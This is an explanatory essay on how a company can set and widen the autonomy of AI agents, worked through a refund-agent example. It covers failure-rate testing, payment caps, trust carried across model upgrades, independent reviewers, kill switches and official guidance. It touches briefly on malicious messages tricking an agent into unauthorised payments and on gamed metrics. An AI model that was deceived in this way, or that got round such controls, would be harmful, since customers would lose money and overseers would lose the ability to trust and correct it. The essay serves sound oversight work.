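A company can fix the failures it knows about, so it may care more about how often new kinds appear. Li and colleagues designed their sequential test to put an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. They applied it to about 5,000 real coding sessions, whose failures they had grouped into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that this chance was below 10%.

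That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee. A refund agent would probably need fewer sessions because it can go wrong in fewer ways than a coding agent. But the method treats all new failures alike, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how much testing rare failures require. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure rule to calculate how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an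 hour.

A perfect record is the most favourable case. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to test. Injuries and crashes are easier to measure, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough for them.

The refund company would have the same difficulty showing that fewer than one decision in a million empties a customer's account. It would need 3 million decisions without such a failure, which would also take 12.5 years at 20,000 decisions a month.

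Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about critical software, such as aircraft controls that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. If an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

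t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer needs to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

An observer who has other reasons to trust the program needs to see less testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including the developer's record with similar products. If all five earlier projects succeeded and the observer had no prior opinion, the expected chance that the sixth succeeds is six in seven, far below the confidence an aircraft needs. They found that combining this record with a long test without failures strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

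Advances in computing have changed part of this argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is right. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A refund company could simulate 3 million requests but would learn little about types of fraud that the simulation omits.

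### Making disasters impossible instead of counting them

The company doesn't have to rely on the agent's record for everything. If the payment system enforces a $500 limit, the agent can't pay out $50,000, no matter how many clean decisions it has made. Google designs its infrastructure on this principle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that no tool an agent uses be able to take down production on its own, regardless of who calls it.

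The company then has to show that the check works, which is usually much easier. Suppose the agent proposes a payment to a stranger's account in fewer than one decision in 1,000, and the payment system misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these payments. If the two failures are independent, fewer than one decision in a million ends in a payment to a stranger. The company can support each figure with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 tests without a failure. It therefore needs about 6,000 tests instead of 3 million, and it can test the payment system in an afternoon on a copy that moves no money. Because either figure could be wrong, its confidence in the combined result is about 90%.

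The weak point is the assumption that the agent and the check on it fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. A second language model that reads the same misleading email as the agent could make the same mistake. A rule that compares two card numbers doesn't read the email, so it is much less likely to fail for the same reason. It can still fail if the card number in the order record is wrong, so the company should test such cases.

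A company can also learn more from counting failures when it limits the loss from each one. If payments are capped at $500, 100 mistakes a month can cost at most $50,000. Without a cap, the company could know that its failure rate is below 0.5% and still know very little about how much it could lose.

Some actions can't be undone and have no natural limit on the harm they can cause. Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 classes and never lets 13 of them run unattended, including deleting a code repository and changing who has access to a system. They argue that a clean record, however long, doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. This is a sensible default, but a company can often redesign the action so that mistakes are recoverable. If deleting a repository only moves it to an archive for 30 days, a few hundred clean decisions may be enough evidence to let an agent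 do it unattended.

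## Does a new model inherit the trust its predecessor earned?

A new model inherits only part of the trust its predecessor earned. A track record belongs to one version of an agent, meaning one combination of model, instructions and tools. When the refund company changes any of these, the old record describes an agent that no longer handles the refunds. The record still has some value because the new version will probably decide most requests the same way, but nobody knows beforehand which ones it will decide differently.

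### Models change faster than records grow

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and the more powerful Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days later, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists measurements of five models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026.

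Suppose the refund company adopts a new model every 48 days. This is manageable for small refunds, since the agent makes 598 decisions in less than a day. But if mistakes take three weeks to surface, the company will spend nearly half of each 48-day period waiting for complete results.

The company can't collect enough evidence in 48 days to stop reviewing $5,000 refunds. It needs about 3,740 decisions without a failure, but it gets only about 800 such requests in that time. Even if all 800 were handled correctly, that would rule out only failure rates above 0.37%, and the threshold is 0.08%. The company also rewrites instructions and adds tools between models, and each of those changes creates a new version.

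### Why a longer time horizon isn't enough

Teams may be tempted to trust each new model because models in general are improving so quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task models complete half the time, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours of skilled human work, up from about one hour in March 2025.

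A 99.5% success target limits a model to much shorter tasks than a 50% target does. In the curve METR fits, shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same amount. The odds are 1 at 50% success, 4 at 80% and 199 at 99.5%. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds by 4. Reaching 199 takes ln 199 ÷ ln 4, or about 3.8, of these fivefold cuts, which makes the task about 470 times shorter. A 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about three and a half minutes at 99.5%.

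If the 80% horizon is instead a tenth of the 50% horizon, the same calculation gives 15 seconds. For a refund that takes a clerk three minutes to decide, the predicted failure rate is 0.44% on the first assumption and 2.2% on the second. The company would give the agent more autonomy only on the first assumption.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly for this reason. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 50% horizon can be imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

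A time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is predictable or erratic. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work inside companies is messier. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, extrapolating the horizon trend predicts tasks 33 times as long as the ones agents manage in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as the ones they manage at Google.

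OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows rapid progress on real work. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But success varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An operator who knew only that the new model was twice as likely to succeed on average could easily assign it work it usually fails at.

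### Reset, inherit or discount

The simplest safe policy is a full reset, in which every new version starts with no earned trust. But if the company changes the agent's instructions once a week, auditing 598 decisions each time takes about 30 hours, or three-quarters of one clerk's 40-hour week. A reset also discourages repairs, because a manager who knows the agent will lose its autonomy if the gift-card instructions are fixed has a reason to leave them broken.

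Under full inheritance, the new version keeps all its predecessor's permissions. This takes no extra work, and it is probably what happens wherever nobody has written a rule. But it makes no allowance for the risk that a change of model will make things worse. Google blames most of its outages on changes, and newer models can be worse at particular jobs. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly went on using Claude Opus 5.5. This is only one person's impression, but a company can't rule out that a more intelligent model will be worse at handling its refunds.

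Discounted inheritance lies between them. The company multiplies the old record by a weight w, from 0 to 1, and adds the new one:

effective record = w × old decisions + new decisions

Suppose the old version made 1,600 decisions without a mistake, and the company counts each as a quarter of a decision by the new version. They then count as 400 of the 598 error-free decisions the company needs, so the new version has to make the other 198. Auditing those 198 takes about ten hours instead of 30. Collecting them takes six days instead of 18 in a canary that gives the agent 5% of refunds.

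The company has to carry over the old version's mistakes as well. If the old version made four mistakes in its 1,600 decisions, that record counts as one mistake in 400. With one mistake, the company needs about 950 decisions in total, so the new version has to make 550 without a mistake.

The discount weakens the guarantee. On their own, 198 clean decisions rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. If the new version fails 0.5% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing, compared with 5% under a full reset. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance is 14% instead of about 0.2%. The company can no longer claim 95% confidence from the test alone, because the result now depends on whether the weight was reasonable.

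Carrying over a discounted record doesn't get the $5,000 refunds to 3,740 clean decisions either. If each version adds 800 and the company keeps a quarter of the accumulated record at each upgrade, the total levels off at about 1,070 (800 ÷ 0.75). To reach 3,740, the company would need a weight of almost 0.8, which is close to full inheritance. It would do better to keep reviewing these refunds or to use each model for longer.

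### What could justify the weight?

Nobody has shown that a quarter is the right weight for a new model, and there is no reason to expect one number to suit every change. Correcting a typo in the instructions warrants a weight near 1, while switching to another developer's model might warrant one near 0.

Some evidence supports giving the old record some weight. When new chatbots differed only slightly from old ones, the old rate of misbehaviour was often a better guide than tests on past conversations. This suggests first testing the new version for large differences, and relying on the old record only if there are none.

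The first step is a regression test, in which the company runs the new version on cases the old one has already handled and looks for answers that got worse. Suppose it replays all 1,600 audited refunds on a copy of the payment system, and the new version pays the same amount to the same account in 1,584 of them. Clerks have already judged those 1,584 payments, so they need to examine only the other 16, which takes 48 minutes.

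If all 16 turn out to be acceptable, the new version has a clean record on 1,600 old cases, which is better evidence than its predecessor's record. The company still shouldn't count them as 1,600 live decisions, because the old cases contain no new products or new kinds of fraud, and the company may have written the agent's instructions with these cases in mind. The weight then has a clearer meaning, which is how well success on old cases predicts success on the next ones.

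The company should also include every mistake that earlier versions made, some reworded requests, and plenty of gift-card orders. If the new version fails in a way the old one never did, the weight for that type of refund should drop to zero. OpenAI's uneven results are also a good reason to set weights by type of work.

The company can then use a canary to check the weight by comparing the new version's live failure rate after each upgrade with the rate its predecessor's record implied. A higher weight is easier to defend if the two rates were close in nine of the last ten upgrades, but if the new version did much worse in three of the ten, the weight was too high. At one upgrade every 48 days, though, ten upgrades take 16 months, so the company will have to start with a low weight and little evidence.

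Some evidence needs no discount after a change of model. If the company tested its payment system's $500 limit 3,000 times, those tests still count in full because the payment system hasn't changed. The company should add tests if the new agent sends kinds of requests that the earlier tests didn't cover.

### The cost of keeping an old model

Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep older models running because upgrades break their workflows. Their instructions may work only because of how a particular model behaves, or their software may need its answers in a particular form. Keeping the old model also lets them switch back if an upgrade goes badly.

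But waiting to adopt a new model can slow a team down. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. If that held for other work, a team that kept the older model would lose nearly half of each working day. A small trial on one task is weak evidence for that, but the loss could be large.

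A company that treats every upgrade only as a risk could end up keeping a less reliable agent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. On the curve with the fivefold gap, one doubling of the horizon would cut the refund agent's failure rate from 0.9% to 0.5%, enough to meet its target after 3.6 months without anyone changing the instructions. This estimate is optimistic because most of the agent's mistakes involve gift cards, and a better model won't fix those if the instructions are wrong.

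Anthropic makes a broader case for moving faster, concluding from its study of how people supervise agents that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with the time Claude Code worked without stopping, which was under an hour in 99.9% of turns.

The comparison exaggerates the gap. METR's five hours is the time a human would need, and METR says agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent that is five times faster would finish a five-hour task in one hour, which is close to the length of the longest turns. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, on tasks where failure has no consequences for a customer.

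Anthropic's argument is more convincing as a warning against leaving permissions unchanged for years. A company that set its rules for a 2025 model may now be paying clerks to catch mistakes the agent no longer makes. The company can check by running the new model in shadow mode on the work people still do.

However, a new model sometimes offers little gain. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newest Claude model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks. A company can probably skip a release like this for tasks such as refunds.

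### Developers and operators pace different things

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to build powerful AI safely. He rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wants the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

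Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and exempts safety research.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress continues too.

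The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it while AI took over more and more of AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

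These are uncertain forecasts of unprecedented events. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. But the extra security work may be worthwhile even if the next model is delayed by only days.

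None of this helps the refund company decide whether to trust a new model with payments. Amodei is trying to control how quickly more capable models appear, but the company has to decide how quickly to give its existing models permission to act. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts its own capabilities research and doesn't require customers to wait.

A developer can delay an operator's upgrade by holding back a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, so a customer who had planned to upgrade would have had to stay with an older model. But when a model is released, the developer's safety tests won't have covered how the model handles that customer's returns policy.

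The refund company can still borrow the idea of a waiting period because the old model keeps working during the wait, which is much the same reason the wait has so little effect on AI research. Suppose the company runs a new version in shadow mode for 14 days while the old one, which fails 0.5% of the time, makes about 9,300 decisions. If the new version would have failed only 0.25% of the time, waiting causes about 23 avoidable mistakes, which cost $1,900 at $80 each. If it would have failed 2% of the time, waiting prevents 140 mistakes and saves $11,200. The wait is worth it if the chance of the bad upgrade is more than one in seven.

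## Who should decide to widen autonomy, and by what procedure?

The manager who runs an agent should propose wider autonomy, and someone who gains nothing from the change should have the power to refuse it. Taking autonomy away should be much easier, so that anyone who sees the agent doing harm can send its work back to human approval at once. SRE teams have long divided authority over software releases in roughly this way. A few companies describe similar arrangements for agents but haven't shown that these prevent failures.

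### A named owner

When a Google service fails, a particular engineer is on call for it. An agent can more easily end up with no one responsible for it. At the refund company, engineers choose the model, the refund manager writes the instructions and the finance department sets the payment limits, so each can assume that another is watching the error budget.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The US standards agency NIST wants every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, which summarises *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Neither proposal goes quite far enough,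 because naming a department doesn't establish whom to call at night, and the engineer who launched an agent may have changed jobs. Each agent's owner should be one person, and the company should name a successor before that person leaves.

IMDA documents one working example, an agent at PwC Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for how people use the agent and for making sure they check its work. A separate risk team advises on controls, and the engineers who built the agent monitor it. But the agent only writes drafts for people to edit, so the example is weak evidence about agents that make payments.

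### Someone who can refuse

An SRE team at Google can decline to support a service that isn't ready and can hand an unreliable one back to its developers. This matters to the developers because they then have to answer the alerts themselves.

The drug company MSD has a similar process for agents, which IMDA reports sorts them into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest may also need an architecture review and testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't allow agents at the higher levels until that software is in place. The case study doesn't include how often reviewers have refused a request, which would be the best sign of whether they can refuse one in practice.

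The company should have people outside the refund manager's team judge the sample, even if the manager is honest. Many refunds are arguable, and a manager who wants the agent to pass will tend to excuse the arguable ones. Suppose the agent gets 0.9% of decisions wrong and must get all 598 decisions in the sample right to pass. If the judges recognise every mistake, its chance of passing is less than 0.5%. If they excuse half of the mistakes, the chance is 7%, and if they excuse four in five, it is 34%.

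The reviewer can be biased too. If the company blames the reviewer for every incident but never for a delay, the reviewer will refuse too many requests, as Google's operators did when they wanted nothing to change. The reviewer's performance targets should include the money the company spends on unnecessary checks.

### The readiness review

Google's SRE book describes a production readiness review, which site reliability engineers carry out before they take over a service. They examine the service's dependencies, monitoring, capacity and emergency procedures, and the developers fix what is missing. For an agent, this review should cover what a track record can't show, such as whether the off switch works and whether an alert at 3 a.m. reaches someone who can use the switch.

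Official guidance recommends much the same checks. IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident.

Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, reviewed the risks before its own agent took over internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handled about 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audited a selection of them every two weeks. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes and production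 releases.

The method is sensible, but Dayos's scoring of access requests as fully reversible is doubtful. If the agent wrongly gives an employee access to salary records, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read them. Someone other than the agent's developer should check such scores.

Telukunta and colleagues object that approving a deployment does not show whether the reviewers can cope with what the agent does afterwards. One answer is to make the approval expire, as Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The refund company could write a similar promotion record for each class of action, listing the agent's version,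 the evidence, the approver and the permission's expiry date.

### Agree the rules before the results arrive

An error budget policy works because everyone accepts it before they know whose release it will stop. The refund company likewise needs to agree on a policy for its agent in advance. If it waits until the budget runs out on day 17 to discuss what to do, the manager will have a strong reason to argue that this month was unusual.

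The evidence on agents consists mainly of recommendations and software features. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls for a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and for software to enforce those responses. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review. Under its scheme, a small change to an agent's instructions might get a light check, while a new model or a change in autonomy might need a full governance review.

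### Reviews that don't look for a culprit

SRE teams write "blameless" postmortems, in which they assume people acted reasonably on what they knew and look for the conditions that let a mistake do damage. If the refund company punishes clerks for approving bad payments, the clerks will report fewer bad payments and reject more good refunds to protect themselves.

Blaming the model can also end an investigation too early. In Amazon's disputed March incidents, the company said that an AI tool had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal document. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats this as an example of language models failing to understand what they process. That may be true, but a new employee could have followed the same document, and switching to a better model wouldn't have fixed it.

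Rabanser and colleagues recommend adopting practices from safety-critical industries, including incident reports and postmortems. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that organisations score near-misses, events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one. For example, if the payment system blocks the refund agent's attempt to pay a stranger, no customer loses money, but the company learns that the payment system was the only safeguard left.

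The agencies' definition of an incident is too narrow for a refund department in one respect. It covers unauthorised payments that nobody instructed the agent to make, but not those that a malicious message tricked the agent into making, because the definition counts such a message as an instruction. The company should review both kinds of payment, because it loses money in both cases.

None of these sources reports whether blameless reviews have reduced agents' failures.

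### Narrowing needs less permission

An on-call engineer can usually roll back a release without asking anyone, while a new release has to pass checks. Google applies the same asymmetry to its agents, and engineers can withdraw the agents' highest permissions with one button. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the human approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that US agencies want an organisation to assess the risks and get senior leaders' agreement before resuming after an incident.

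The costs justify the difference. If a clerk suspects that the refund agent is misreading the deadline for returns, checking every decision for a day costs about $1,330. If the clerk is right, the agent would make 67 bad decisions that day without the checks, at a loss of $5,360. Clerks who know what to look for should catch nearly all of these decisions, so narrowing the agent's autonomy is worthwhile even if the suspicion has only a one in four chance of being right.

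People will hesitate to stop an agent if it takes months to restore its permissions. After a false alarm, the reliability lead should be able to restore them the same day, with the track record intact. After a real fault, the corrected agent is a new version and needs new evidence.

### What targets and rankings reward

A target for AI use or pull requests could plausibly lead someone to give an agent unsafe permissions, though nobody has shown that Amazon's reported target for AI use did so, or the pull-request target at the company that He and colleagues studied.

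Suppose the refund company tells every department to let agents settle 95% of cases alone. Of the 20,000 monthly requests, 500 involve large amounts or a different account, and another 1,000 involve gift cards, which the agent often gets wrong. If clerks approve all of these, the agent settles 92.5% alone. To reach the target, the manager would have to let the agent settle 500 of the cases that clerks should check, based on the evidence. If those are gift-card requests, the company will save $1,000 in checks but lose $5,400 to about 68 mistakes.

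Ranking departments may be worse than setting a target. A manager can stop after reaching a target, but a ranking always puts some department last, even if every department has set its agent's autonomy correctly. The payments team would also compete with teams whose agents only summarise meetings.

Companies can encourage people to use agents without rewarding them for removing approvals. Google's head of SRE, Matt Zelesko, urges engineers to use AI in their everyday work and says leaders must give them time to learn. Google also strictly limits what agents may change in production. A better measure for the refund manager would be the total cost of refunds, including mistakes and checks.

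### The case against central review

The team that runs an agent sees its mistakes every day, while central reviewers work from a form. Zelesko wants engineers throughout SRE to find out what works for them and share it, rather than have a central team build the skills that Google's agents use. Waiting for a committee also costs money. If an agent is ready to settle 18,500 small refunds a month on its own, each month of delay adds $37,000 for checking those refunds.

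People may also avoid the review, as Google's developers did when they relabelled launches as "flag flips". An employee who has waited six weeks for approval may connect an unapproved agent to a work account, and then the company has no owner, record or off switch for it.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, found that some of the friction was unnecessary. It introduced coding agents in stages, starting with its own staff and less critical systems, and at first didn't let the agents connect to external tools. Its trial system for making those connections safely required developers to set up complicated isolated environments on their own computers. GovTech has since replaced most of that work with a managed gateway and protections built into the coding tools. It doesn't report whether this reduced unapproved use. The evidence that central review increases such use is mostly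 anecdotal.

These are good arguments against sending every decision to one committee, but weaker ones against an independent veto over payments. Zelesko was discussing who should develop agents' skills, not who should approve their actions. MSD's arrangement seems a reasonable compromise, because low-risk agents get through quickly and reviewers spend their time on the others. The refund company could let the manager approve new read-only tasks alone. For payments, the reviewer could have five working days to answer. An unanswered request would then go to a senior executive, and should never be approved by default.

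### Thresholds and official guidance

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot into production. The requirements should be stricter when nobody checks the agent's work. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works autonomously. They don't propose specific minimum scores, and they warn that developers can game the measures and that a good score alone doesn't justify deployment.

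IMDA agrees on gradual rollout and testing but puts more weight on the consequences of an action. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions and lists payments as an example. Read literally, this would require a clerk to approve every refund, however good the agent's record is. But IMDA's framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. That rule is better for refunds because a company can afford to lose $80 occasionally, even if it can't get the money back.

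The two approaches complement each other because the consequences of an action determine how low the agent's failure rate has to be, and the agent's track record shows whether the rate is that low.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document calls these systems "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, according to Biometric Update. The term is therefore no reason for a company to ignore the document if its own agent seems ordinary. The agencies recommend independent auditors and approval by senior leaders, but they don't say what failure rate those leaders should accept.

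### What is binding?

Most of this guidance is voluntary. Singapore's framework provides guidance and recommends measures, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The US agencies call their practices voluntary, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to produce voluntary guidelines. NIST also acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all its principles for agent identity, and it has not yet published a practical guide.

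The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems by people who can interpret what the system does, intervene and override it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary refund agent probably falls outside the category. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so companies should check which date applies to them.

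Existing law still applies to the refund agent. In a 2024 case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a tribunal in British Columbia held a company responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The refund company should expect to be held responsible for its agent's promises too. IMDA also advises companies to agree in their contracts with suppliers on who is responsible for security, performance and data.

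### A complete decision for the refund agent

Suppose clerks currently approve every refund, and the manager asks to let the agent pay small ones alone. The company has decided to keep the current model for at least three months so that it can use the evidence it collects. The promotion record might look like this:

| Item | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Class of action | Refunds of up to $500 to the original card, excluding orders that involve gift cards; about 18,500 a month |
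| Objective | 99.5% acceptable over a rolling 30 days, which permits 92 bad decisions |
| Record | Seven mistakes in a random sample of 3,400 proposals from the current version; the company fixed the sample size and a limit of ten mistakes beforehand |
| Remaining budget | About 50 of the 92, counting mistakes in the agent's proposals before clerks corrected them |
| Prohibited actions | The payment system rejects larger refunds, other accounts, gift-card orders, refunds that exceed what the customer paid, and totals above $10,000 an hour |
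| Approver | The refund manager proposes, finance staff judge the sample, and the reliability lead approves or refuses |
| Trial | The agent pays a random 20% of the class alone for 30 days, and finance staff check every payment the next day |
| Expiry | The permission ends 90 days after the trial unless the reliability lead renews it |

The finance staff took the sample over two weeks and then waited three more for late complaints. The company had hidden 50 wrong refunds among the cases to test the staff's attention, and they found 45. With seven mistakes in 3,400 decisions, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of mistakes its staff would notice is below 0.39%. If they notice 90% of mistakes, as in the test, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.43%. If they notice only 80%, it is 0.48%, just within the objective.

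Approving the trial also saves money. Ending the routine checks saves $37,000 a month, and auditing 1,200 refunds a month costs $2,400. The agent makes about 42 mistakes a month in this class. If clerks have been catching half of them, ending the checks lets through another 21, which cost about $1,700 in total. After these costs, the company saves roughly $33,000 a month, so the reliability lead should approve the trial.

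During the trial, the agent will pay about 3,700 refunds on its own. It passes if the finance staff find no more than ten mistakes. It has about an 85% chance of passing if its true failure rate matches its recorded rate, and about a 6% chance if the true rate is 0.5%.

Any of these events returns the whole class to human approval:

- The agent makes a payment that the record prohibits, even once.
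- The finance staff find an eleventh mistake during the trial.
- After the trial, they find more than six mistakes in a monthly audit of 1,200.
- The company changes the model, instructions, tools or refund policy and hasn't yet tested the new version.
- Nobody has audited the agent for a month, or it no longer has an owner.

The limit of six in the monthly audit allows for chance. An agent with the recorded failure rate would exceed it about one month in 70, while one that got 1% of decisions wrong would exceed it about nine months in ten. Any clerk can stop the agent as soon as they suspect a fault, without waiting for the audit.

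### A request to refuse

Encouraged by the trial, the manager asks to let the agent send refunds to a different account when a customer's old card has closed. The company gets 100 such requests a month. The agent has proposed 300 of these payments over three months, and the finance staff found nothing wrong with any of them.

The reliability lead should say no. A run of 300 decisions without a mistake rules out only failure rates above 1%. If a mistake sends an average of $1,000 to a thief and clerks catch half of the mistakes, a $2 check saves more than it costs whenever the failure rate is above 0.4%. The company would need 748 decisions without a mistake to rule out a rate that high, which would take more than seven months. Even that might not be enough, because thieves may try new stories once they learn that clerks no longer approve these payments.

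Whoever refuses to widen an agent's autonomy should tell the manager what could change that decision. The company could hold each payment for a day and ask the customer to confirm the new account through a phone number already on file, which would protect the money even if someone deceived the agent. But ending these checks would save at most $200 a month, or five hours of a clerk's time, and one stolen refund would cancel out five months of savings.
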